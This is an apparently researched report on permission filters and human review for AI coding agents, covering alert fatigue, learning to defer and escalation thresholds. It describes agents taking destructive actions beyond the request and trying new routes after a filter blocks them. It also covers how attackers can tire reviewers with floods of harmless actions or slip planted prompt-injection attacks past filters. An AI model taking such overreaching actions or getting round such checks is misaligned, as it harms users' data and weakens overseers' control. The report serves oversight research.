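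The 30% doesn't measure how often the filter misses harmful actions in everyday use. Unnecessary calls aren't always harmful, and Anthropic designed the filter to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, rather than all unnecessary ones. The program also generated the calls, and an agent might never propose most of them. To make Claude Code attempt a particular call, the researchers had to put an instruction in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. When they put the instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, which is expected because the filter treats the user's words as permission.

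The study helps explain why auto mode did so well in the Trajectory Labs comparison. Sharma and colleagues also gave the filter the calls that AgentDojo's planted attacks depend on, and it would have let 74 of 581 attacks through. In the Trajectory Labs test, the filter mattered only if an attack first deceived the agent, and the Claude models were rarely deceived. If an attacker deceived them more often, more attacks might get through than the result of zero in 720 suggests.

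### Why Auto-review has had less outside testing

Independent researchers have tested auto mode more than Auto-review, partly because of how the two products work. Wu and colleagues compared auto mode with their own system, Caper, but left out Auto-review because most harms in their tasks happen inside the user's project, where Codex's default sandbox allows such actions without review. In one task, the user asks for a database migration with `make migrate`, and the command also deletes three tables. Auto mode, using another company's model to make the decision, reviewed the command and allowed it. In Codex, the same command could run inside the sandbox without reaching the reviewer.

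Testing the two reviewers on the same actions would therefore require changing Codex's sandbox settings, so the result would no longer describe the product people use. Comparing the complete products would be more informative for users, if researchers counted harm both inside and outside the sandbox.

### Who uses the filters

Anthropic first offered auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview on its Team plan. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another mode. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A downloaded project can't turn auto mode on through its own settings files.

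On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published safety data covers only Claude Code, so the office tasks in *Ajar* may be more relevant than the coding tests for people who use the other apps to handle email or calendars.

When OpenAI described Auto-review in May 2026, users still had to turn it on. By the end of April, it already accounted for most of the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI's staff processed with the Codex desktop app.

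Customers' reports are mostly favourable, but Anthropic chose which ones to publish. For *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product blog, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies. Only Gusto, a payroll software company, gave a figure for blocks, reporting that 10% of sessions had at least one denial. One Gusto engineer said the blocks he had seen were justified, but false alarms alone could account for the 10%.

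Engineers at all three companies limit what the filter may decide. Those at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use fixed rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. One Nuro engineer leaves agents running overnight but personally checks each comment Claude makes when it reviews a colleague's code. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, where all 550 employees have Claude Code, configured the filter not to approve messages to other people. A Gusto engineer turns auto mode off and checks every action when he works on live infrastructure.

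Anthropic also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and that auto-mode users on business plans submit about 25% more pull requests. The pull-request figure has the same weakness as the flagged-session comparison, because people who turn on auto mode may already be the heaviest users of coding agents and might have submitted more pull requests without it.

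## How do repeated alerts affect the people who review them?

People who answer one approval request after another often approve dangerous ones. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, a decline in attention as alerts accumulate. Reviewers can also fail because earlier alerts were false, because real harm is rare, or because the alert contains too little information to judge the action. A better filter helps with some of these problems, but it can also make people trust it too much.

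### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested human approval directly in 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it was harmless. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

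The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed.

| | Filter blocked | Filter allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the filter could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than the filter alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the filter blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the filter seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

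Giving the testers the final decision would have produced a much worse result. If the filter had referred every command it flagged to them, and they had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have stopped 137 dangerous commands and approved the other 800. A warning from the filter would probably have made them more careful, but the experiment didn't include one.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the filter's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers each figure is based on, or whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others in their tasks or habits. Even if the accumulated prompts caused the whole decline, they would explain only a small part of the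 failures to refuse, because testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session.

The 13.6% may not apply to engineers at work. The testers weren't protecting their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake, so they had less reason to read each command, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so both the testers and the filter should have caught them more easily than an overeager action that resembles the user's request. In Ji and colleagues' test with ambiguous requests, the filter caught only 19% of the unsafe actions.

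Anthropic sells the filter and has published only a summary of the study. The summary doesn't give the number of different commands. If there were only a few, the 89% could depend heavily on which ones they were. The summary also omits how often the testers and the filter stopped harmless commands, so the catch rates alone can't show whether the testers or the filter judged better. The filter probably didn't do well merely by blocking nearly everything, because its false-alarm rate at launch was 0.4%.

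### Approval rates in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's first account of auto mode. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer commands they disliked.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, but the two rates don't measure the same thing. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different approach, so many of these rejections may have nothing to do with danger.

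Many users avoid prompts by writing rules that approve shell commands in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had such a rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, but it isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Also, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These rules and settings affect the 97% approval rate, which covers only the requests that still produce a prompt.

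A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. Users who approve 97% reject 30 requests in 1,000, far more than the single harmful one. Finding out how carefully they review requires checking which requests they approved.

Hospital researchers have checked whether doctors were right to override drug alerts. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may warn about an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unsuitable dose, and the doctor can override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of these overrides. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In studies that assessed the overrides against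 guidelines and patients' records, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

Alerts with similar override rates can differ widely in how often the overrides are appropriate. In one of the reviewed studies, clinicians overrode 81.9% of drug-allergy alerts, and 96.5% of those overrides were appropriate. In another, they overrode 78.2% of alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate.

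Even clinicians who frequently override alerts are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% appropriate. But the remaining third put patients at risk of conditions such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

### Tiredness and repetition

Approval rates alone can't show why a reviewer makes mistakes. A tired reviewer should do better after a rest. One who has learned to distrust the alerts may not improve until the alerts become more accurate, and one who can't tell what a command does may get even the first prompt of the day wrong.

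Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One was overload, in which clinicians have too much information and too little time to find what matters. The other was desensitisation, in which people respond less to the same alert as they get used to it. The researchers used records from 112 primary care clinicians, who received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and more than 326,000 drug alerts.

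Clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders about as often as their colleagues. But for each additional reminder clinicians received per visit on average, they were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders to the same clinician about the same patient within a year.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. They followed six new reminders from the month they were introduced, and only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a drop. Many patients who came later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. In an earlier trial they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

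The study did not assign clinicians different numbers of reminders, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. Ignoring a repeat may also be the right decision if the clinician has already dealt with the matter. Clinicians who dismissed the first copy of a reminder dismissed later copies 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% for those who accepted the first.

For people supervising coding agents, the results suggest that dozens of near-identical prompts may impair review more than a long working day does. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits this explanation, but their expectations could also explain it. After 50 harmless prompts, even a tester who isn't tired may conclude that the next one will be harmless too.

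Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and sharing long or risky jobs among several reviewers. These measures address tiredness, but they would do less for a reviewer who has correctly learned that nearly all the alerts are false.

### False alarms and lost trust

The "cry wolf" effect is a loss of trust caused by false alarms. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing critical events, so most alarms are false. Operators then trust the system less, respond more slowly, or stop responding.

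*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found this effect in student pilots, who did a task similar to flying while an alert system helped them watch for other aircraft. As false alerts increased, the pilots followed the system's alerts less often and did better at the flying task, so ignoring the alerts left them more attention for flying. Distrusting a poor alarm can be sensible, even though it makes people more likely to ignore a true alert.

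Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 real alerts warning air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts didn't ignore true alerts or respond to them late more often. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

The result is weak evidence that reviewers of agent actions would keep responding to alerts. The controllers were evidently watching the traffic themselves, so they didn't depend on the alerts to discover a conflict, whereas a programmer who has left an agent running may have no other sign that something is wrong. The controllers' alerts were also right about half the time. Based on the launch figures, only about 17% of the flags from Claude Code's filter would be right if one action in 1,000 were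 harmful.

Evidence from driving is mixed too. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warnings in both the high- and low-reliability conditions. In several earlier simulator studies it cites, false alarms made drivers less likely to respond, while in others drivers responded similarly at different false-alarm rates.

Distrust can also lead people to switch off a system's ability to act. In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of the US retailer Target to steal customers' card details. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, recount that a new detection tool alerted Target's security team in Bangalore, which passed the alert to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that feature. Alahmadi and colleagues write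 that security teams often disable such features because they don't trust their tools enough to let them disrupt the business.

In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some participants reported less fatigue from alerts that weren't very useful, because they had stopped relying on them. A survey that asks reviewers only whether they feel tired could therefore miss those who no longer rely on the alerts.

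### When real harm is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an unreliable alarm to distrust. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons. People may become worse at distinguishing targets from other objects, or they may demand more evidence before they report one. The theory measures these separately:

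d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is recall, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the person distinguishes the two kinds of case better. A higher c means the person needs more evidence before reporting a target.

Suppose that when targets were common, the people in Wolfe's experiment had also raised false alarms on 7% of the images without a target. Their d′ would be about 2.95 and their c would be 0. If d′ stayed the same while the miss rate rose to 30%, c would rise to about 0.95 and the false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.8%.

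With 10,000 images and 100 targets, misses would rise from 7 to 30, but false alarms would fall from 693 to about 75, so the person would make far fewer errors in total. The change would be harmful overall only if a miss were more than about 27 times as bad as a false alarm, which could easily be true for a weapon in a bag or a deleted database.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, supports the second explanation. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1). Their ability to distinguish targets didn't change reliably. Professional screeners didn't differ significantly from novices in either respect.

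The shift was larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Users of coding agents may get a similar signal each time they approve a command and notice no harm, even though some may have occurred.

The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which can happen when journals favor striking results. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the comparisons they identified. Most of the experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and few went below 1%, so they cover little of the range of rates that may matter for agents.

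Judging a command also differs from searching an image because the reviewer often has to work out consequences that aren't visible on the screen. But in medical screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, the image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also waits for an answer, so neither reviewer misses the target because it disappeared.

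One possible remedy is to make targets temporarily more common. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which short periods with many targets, and feedback on each decision, made people more willing to report targets afterwards. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening gave no higher sensitivity than having two people screen each case. The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend may therefore be more useful for measuring reviewers' attention than for improving it.

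### Alerts with too little information

A careful reviewer can still make the wrong decision if the alert leaves out relevant facts. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

The interviews showed that most of these supposed false positives were "benign triggers", alarms that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because older systems need it. A filter for coding agents raises a similar alarm when it flags a deletion the user asked for, and the reviewer needs to know about the request to decide.

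Analysts complained that alarms often didn't show what had triggered them or include enough information about the network and the business. In the survey, 15 of the 20 respondents agreed that keeping up with network changes was difficult but necessary for judging an alert. Analysts would need this information even if they were rested and trusted the tool completely.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts that the security centre of a US supercomputing facility received between 2018 and 2022. The centre had nine staff and received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Spending ten seconds on each of 24,000 alerts would take about 67 hours. From 2020, software handled some of the alerts automatically.

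Only 0.01% of these alerts were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers. The figures come from one centre with an unusually open network, so other organisations may have a different mix. Still, they show why an alert can be technically correct and waste a reviewer's time.

Unlike security analysts, users of coding agents know what they asked for. But a prompt that shows only a command may not show what the command will delete or who owns it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate description of what it would do. A user who does this can approve a harmful action even after reading everything on the screen.

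### What a better filter can change

A more accurate filter reduces some causes of missed harm more than others.

| Cause | Typical sign | What a better filter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Reviewers do worse during a session and recover after a rest | Reduce the number of prompts, but not the rest of the workload |
| Learned distrust | Reviewers respond less as false alarms become more common | Reduce false alarms, though trust may take time to recover |
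| Rare harm | Misses rise while false alarms fall | Send reviewers a group of actions in which harm is more common |
| Too little information | Even fresh reviewers make mistakes | Help only if it also supplies the missing facts |

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, about 17% of the actions that Claude Code's filter flags would be harmful. A person who reviewed only flagged actions would find harm much more often than one who reviewed every action, which should make them more willing to refuse an action. But most flags would still be false, so the reviewer could learn to distrust them.

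The actions that the filter lets through become harder to spot-check. A reviewer would find harm in only about one in 5,900, nearly six times less often than without the filter.

A more accurate filter doesn't give the reviewer more information unless its alerts include what it detects, such as uncommitted work in a folder. In Wu and colleagues' tests of Caper, a reviewing model made much better decisions when it was given a report of a command's effects. People might benefit in the same way, but the tests used a model as the reviewer.

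### Trusting a quiet filter

Reviewers who trust the filter too much assume that nothing is wrong when they receive no alert. This failure differs from that of tired or distrustful reviewers, who dismiss the alerts they receive.

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means responding to an alarm, from reliance. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as taking the lack of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong. False alarms mainly discourage compliance. A filter that rarely interrupts and is usually right encourages reliance, even when it has missed a harmful action.

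Researchers call it complacency when people monitor an automated system too little and so miss its failures. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, this is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment described there, people noticed more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. As a filter becomes more accurate, the people monitoring it can therefore become less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

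Suppose the filter wrongly allows an agent to delete a colleague's branch. No prompt appears, so showing fewer prompts or giving the user a break can't help. To catch the mistake, the user would have to check the agent's actions with no sign that anything was wrong. In the security centre that Yang and colleagues studied, the network alerts did not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks, so even an analyst who read every alert would have missed them.

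Anthropic's experiment doesn't measure this effect. The combined catch rate of 89.6% depends on the assumption that testers would have read the prompts just as carefully if they had known a filter was also checking the commands. If they had relied on the filter, they might have approved some of the six dangerous commands that only they caught.

Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, people lose practice and know less about the current situation, so they are less prepared when they have to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI to keep their skills from declining.

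Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer who has let the filter handle everything else for weeks may have less of the knowledge needed to review those changes well.

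## How many alerts should reach a person?

A filter should refer an action to a person when the harm that the review is likely to prevent outweighs the disruption it causes. Reviewers' mistakes complicate this threshold. People catch fewer harmful actions as prompts accumulate, so each prompt can also weaken later reviews.

### A threshold based on costs

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful action through, and I the cost of interrupting someone. If the reviewer always decides correctly, allowing the action has an expected cost of p × M, and escalating it costs I. The filter should therefore escalate when:

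p × M > I, or equivalently p > I / M

Turan's penalties are 50 for the worst misses and 1 for a false alarm, so the threshold for alerting a person is a 1/50, or 2%, chance of harm. Allowing an action with a 3% chance of harm carries an average penalty of 1.5, which is more than the penalty for a false alarm. At a 1% chance, the average penalty is only 0.5.

The less serious a harm is, the more likely it should be before the filter alerts a person. If losing a temporary file is twice as bad as an interruption, the filter should send an alert only when the loss is more likely than not. If losing a live database is 10,000 times as bad as an interruption, even a 0.01% chance justifies an alert.

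The rule needs a real probability of harm, but a model's risk score of 2 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean that 2% of such actions are harmful. The filter must also distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. On Turan's 125 deliberately difficult actions, the filter based on Claude Haiku did this so poorly that escalating everything produced the lowest loss. With the stronger Claude Sonnet, the policy with the lowest loss allowed only a few actions without review.

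Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### A reviewer who gets tired

The simple rule assumes a reviewer who catches every harmful action, however many prompts came before. If the reviewer catches only a share r of them, a review prevents r × p × M of expected harm, and the threshold becomes:

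p > I / (r × M)

If an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of harmful actions and the costs stay the same, the threshold for showing an action to the reviewer rises from 2% to 10%. An action with a 5% chance of harm is worth showing to a fresh reviewer but not to an exhausted one. The action is still just as risky, so the filter may have to block it instead.

Turan models the decline in reliability with this formula:

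r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the person has reviewed so far. C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before reliability starts to fall. The slope is the loss of reliability with each further review, and r_min is the minimum reliability. Turan uses a slope of 0.02 and a minimum of 0.2.

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action up to the 25th review. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each review, reaching 0.6 at the 45th and its minimum of 0.2 at the 65th. From then on, the reviewer approves four out of five harmful actions.

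Past capacity, one more prompt therefore lowers the chance of catching each later harmful action by two percentage points. If a miss counts as a loss of 50, the simple threshold leaves out an expected loss of 1 for each harmful action still to come, which is as large as the loss from the interruption itself.

Turan ran the simulation on the same 125 actions, of which 83 count as dangerous because they needed approval or should have been blocked.

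| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through 57% of the dangerous actions, compared with 42% at the best escalation rate, a difference of about 12 actions. A filter that escalates too little allows dangerous actions itself, while escalating too much tires the reviewer, who then approves them.

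This result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, and nobody has measured such a curve in people who review agents' actions. When the filter escalates everything in the simulation, every miss comes from fatigue, so a reviewer who never tired would miss nothing and full escalation would be safest. Full escalation would also let through the least harm if the reviewer caught a low but constant share of harmful actions, because extra prompts would not make later reviews worse. Turan presents the result as a reason to study real reviewers, not as a finding about them.

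Turan also assumes, optimistically, that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated fatigue over sessions of ten tasks and found that the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed fatigue. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. A designer therefore can't take the 64% from Turan's simulation as a target for a real product.

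An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. Turan simulates this attack by hiding one harmful action behind a series of harmless ones. If the filter escalates 88% of routine actions, the reviewer approves the harmful action 40% of the time when the attacker uses 50 harmless ones. If the filter escalates only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, the attack succeeds roughly 80% of the time at either escalation rate.

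### Learning to defer

Researchers in a field called learning to defer train systems to choose between their own decision and a person's. An older method, rejection learning, passes on any case the model is unsure about. But passing on a case is useful only if the person is more likely to get it right. A learning-to-defer system estimates both chances and defers when:

probability that the person is right ≥ probability that the model is right

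Most of these systems are designed as if the person's accuracy were fixed and their time to review cases unlimited. Turan draws on two methods that relax these assumptions. DeCCaF limits how many cases each person receives, and FALCON lets accuracy change with workload.

#### DeCCaF: costs and limited capacity

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built DeCCaF for teams that review possible fraud. It has three parts:

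1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge that case correctly. It learns from past decisions and needs only one reviewer's decision per case.
3. An assignment program takes a batch of cases, such as a day's work, and distributes them among the classifier and the reviewers. It looks for the distribution with the most expected correct decisions, while keeping each reviewer within a set number of cases.

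The researchers give more serious mistakes more weight when they train the two models. The assignment program assigns the whole batch together because assigning each case separately could send everything to the best reviewer.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank-account applications with teams of nine simulated analysts. Another model first flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF decided who should judge each one. In one scenario, a missed fraud cost about 18 times as much as a false alarm, with these results:

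| Who decides | Cost of errors per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 |
| Earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 |

Across six scenarios with different costs and numbers of alerts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It clearly beat the alternatives in five scenarios. In the other, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, it did no better than random assignment. The model of the reviewers could not predict their mistakes at that cost ratio.

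DeCCaF keeps each person's workload within a set limit but doesn't account for tiredness below that limit. It assumes that a person is as likely to be correct on the last case of the day as on the first.

#### FALCON: accuracy that changes with workload

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) developed FALCON to account for the decline in a reviewer's performance as their workload grows. Their simulated reviewer improves briefly while warming up, then gets worse along an S-shaped curve. The workload rises by one for each case sent to the reviewer and stays the same when the model handles a case.

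Deferring a case therefore affects how well the reviewer will judge later ones. FALCON is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision over a sequence of 100 or 200 images. It can decide not to defer a case where the reviewer would help only a little, to keep them fresh for a harder one. During training, a penalty keeps the number of deferred cases within a chosen range.

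The researchers compared FALCON with four earlier methods. The scores below are roughly the average accuracy, in percent, over all possible ways to divide the work between the model and the person. Each method was tested on the same fatigue pattern it was trained on.

| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Tires normally | 76.9 | 73.1 |
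| Tires rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

FALCON's advantage grew from less than one point to five as fatigue became more severe. It also scored higher than the others on fatigue patterns it had not trained on. Zhang and colleagues also tested it using a decline measured in people reading mammograms, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best, but the reviewers were still simulated and the images were of colon tissue, not mammograms. The model also treats every case as equally tiring, though checking a long script probably takes more effort than checking a single command.

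#### Tracking a reviewer's recent answers

A system can also track the reviewer's accuracy, without assuming a particular fatigue curve. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trained a system that receives the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested it on real answers from three people who had each labelled 200 images. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a method that ignored time, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

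Most of the improvement came from patterns learned in training. In simulations where reviewers followed the expected pattern, withholding all feedback worsened results by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when a reviewer's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

This approach is harder to apply to agent actions because people may never learn whether an approval was correct. Planted errors would supply some known answers but would also take up the reviewer's attention. If the system stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it also can't detect that the reviewer has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending a case occasionally to check.

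### Policies for coding agents

Coding tools mostly use simpler policies. They differ in which actions reach a person and in what happens to the rest.

#### Escalating after repeated blocks

Claude Code's auto mode blocks flagged actions and asks the user only after several denials. If agents take 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the filter performs as it did at launch, it will flag about 8 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. If all 48 went to Turan's simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25, the reviewer would approve about one of the 8 harmful ones. If the filter blocks all 48 instead, none of those 8 will run, and the agent can usually find another way to do the harmless work.

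The drawback is that the agent gets more attempts before anyone looks. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of three would succeed would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The real figure could be lower, because the filter is likely to treat similar attempts alike. But agents do try different approaches. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit.

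Limiting repeated requests also helps against attackers. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, flooding a simulated reviewer with requests always worked when there was no limit. Restrictions that included a lockout after denials reduced the success rate to 45–60%.

#### Ranking by severity

A tool can ask a person about only the actions that would do the most damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules block some actions and allow others, and a person judges the rest. The rules depend on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage a mistake would do.

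The order of review also matters if reviewers tire. Under Turan's formula with a capacity of 25, a person who reviewed all 125 actions would let through about 37% of the 83 dangerous ones if those came first, and about 74% if they came last. Even with every action escalated, a perfect ranking would therefore do better than the best escalation rate in the simulation.

An agent usually can't propose its next action until it knows whether the current one may run, so ranking alerts is most useful when several agents are waiting for the same reviewer. The ranking should combine severity with the probability of harm. If it used severity alone, routine changes to a live system that the user has clearly requested would always come before a suspicious transfer of a less important file.

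#### Grouping requests

A user can approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the ways existing systems reduce fatigue. In the branch example, the agent could show one list of twelve branches instead of asking about each deletion. The user could then compare the branches and notice one that belongs to a colleague.

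But one careless approval would delete all twelve branches. The software also has to check that the agent deletes only the branches on the list and asks again if the plan changes. Allowing all future deletions would avoid more prompts, but the user would be approving actions that nobody has described yet.

Agents can also ask fewer questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limited customer-service agents to between one and three optional questions per task. Across eight models, this reduced a score for the user's effort by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task reward. The users were simulated. The limit didn't apply to confirmations that the service's policy required, so the result supports limiting clarifying questions, not safety approvals. But a clarifying question can prevent later alerts, for instance if the agent asks whether "clean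 up old branches" includes those on the server.

#### Auditing a random sample

None of these policies shows a person the harmful actions that the filter wrongly allows. Reviewing a random sample of allowed actions afterwards can find some of them without making an agent wait.

Harmful actions are so rare among allowed actions that the sample has to be large. If 1 in 1,000 actions were harmful, about one in every 5,900 actions that Claude Code's filter allows would be harmful. A person who overlooked none of them would have to check about 59,000 allowed actions to find ten on average.

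In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) illustrates the same difficulty with 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. A representative sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. An auditor can instead sample more heavily from the risky groups and weight the results to match ordinary traffic. The sample must still include some low-scoring actions, because the filter may have given a harmful action a low score.

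Random samples also help check reviewers. Under DeCCaF, a skilled analyst may receive the hardest cases and so appear to perform worse than colleagues. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving everyone randomly chosen cases, to compare them fairly and to retrain the system as analysts' behaviour changes.

### Accepting misses to keep users' trust

OpenAI's automatic code reviewer comments on proposed changes to a program. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that the company deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They weigh the value of a comment as follows:

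value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 10 units of work, checking any comment takes 1, and a false alarm does a further 2 units of damage. The reviewer should then comment only if it is more than 25% likely to be right, a much higher threshold than the 2% for a serious harmful action.

OpenAI reports that developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. This suggests that people still read the comments, but it doesn't measure precision, since a developer may ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change. The company also reports that fewer accepted changes need bug fixes later, but it gives no figure.

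Trębacz and colleagues make the opposite choice for automatic checks used while training a model. They try to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept more false alarms, because no developer has to read each one.

Missing a problem is more acceptable in a code review than in an action filter because the review is only advice. Tests or a colleague may still find the bug, and the team can often fix the program later. If a filter lets an agent delete the only copy of a database, later checks can't bring it back. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe, which would weaken the other checks on the code.

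A filter for irreversible actions can still fail if it prompts users too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts gave too little information about what a command would do.

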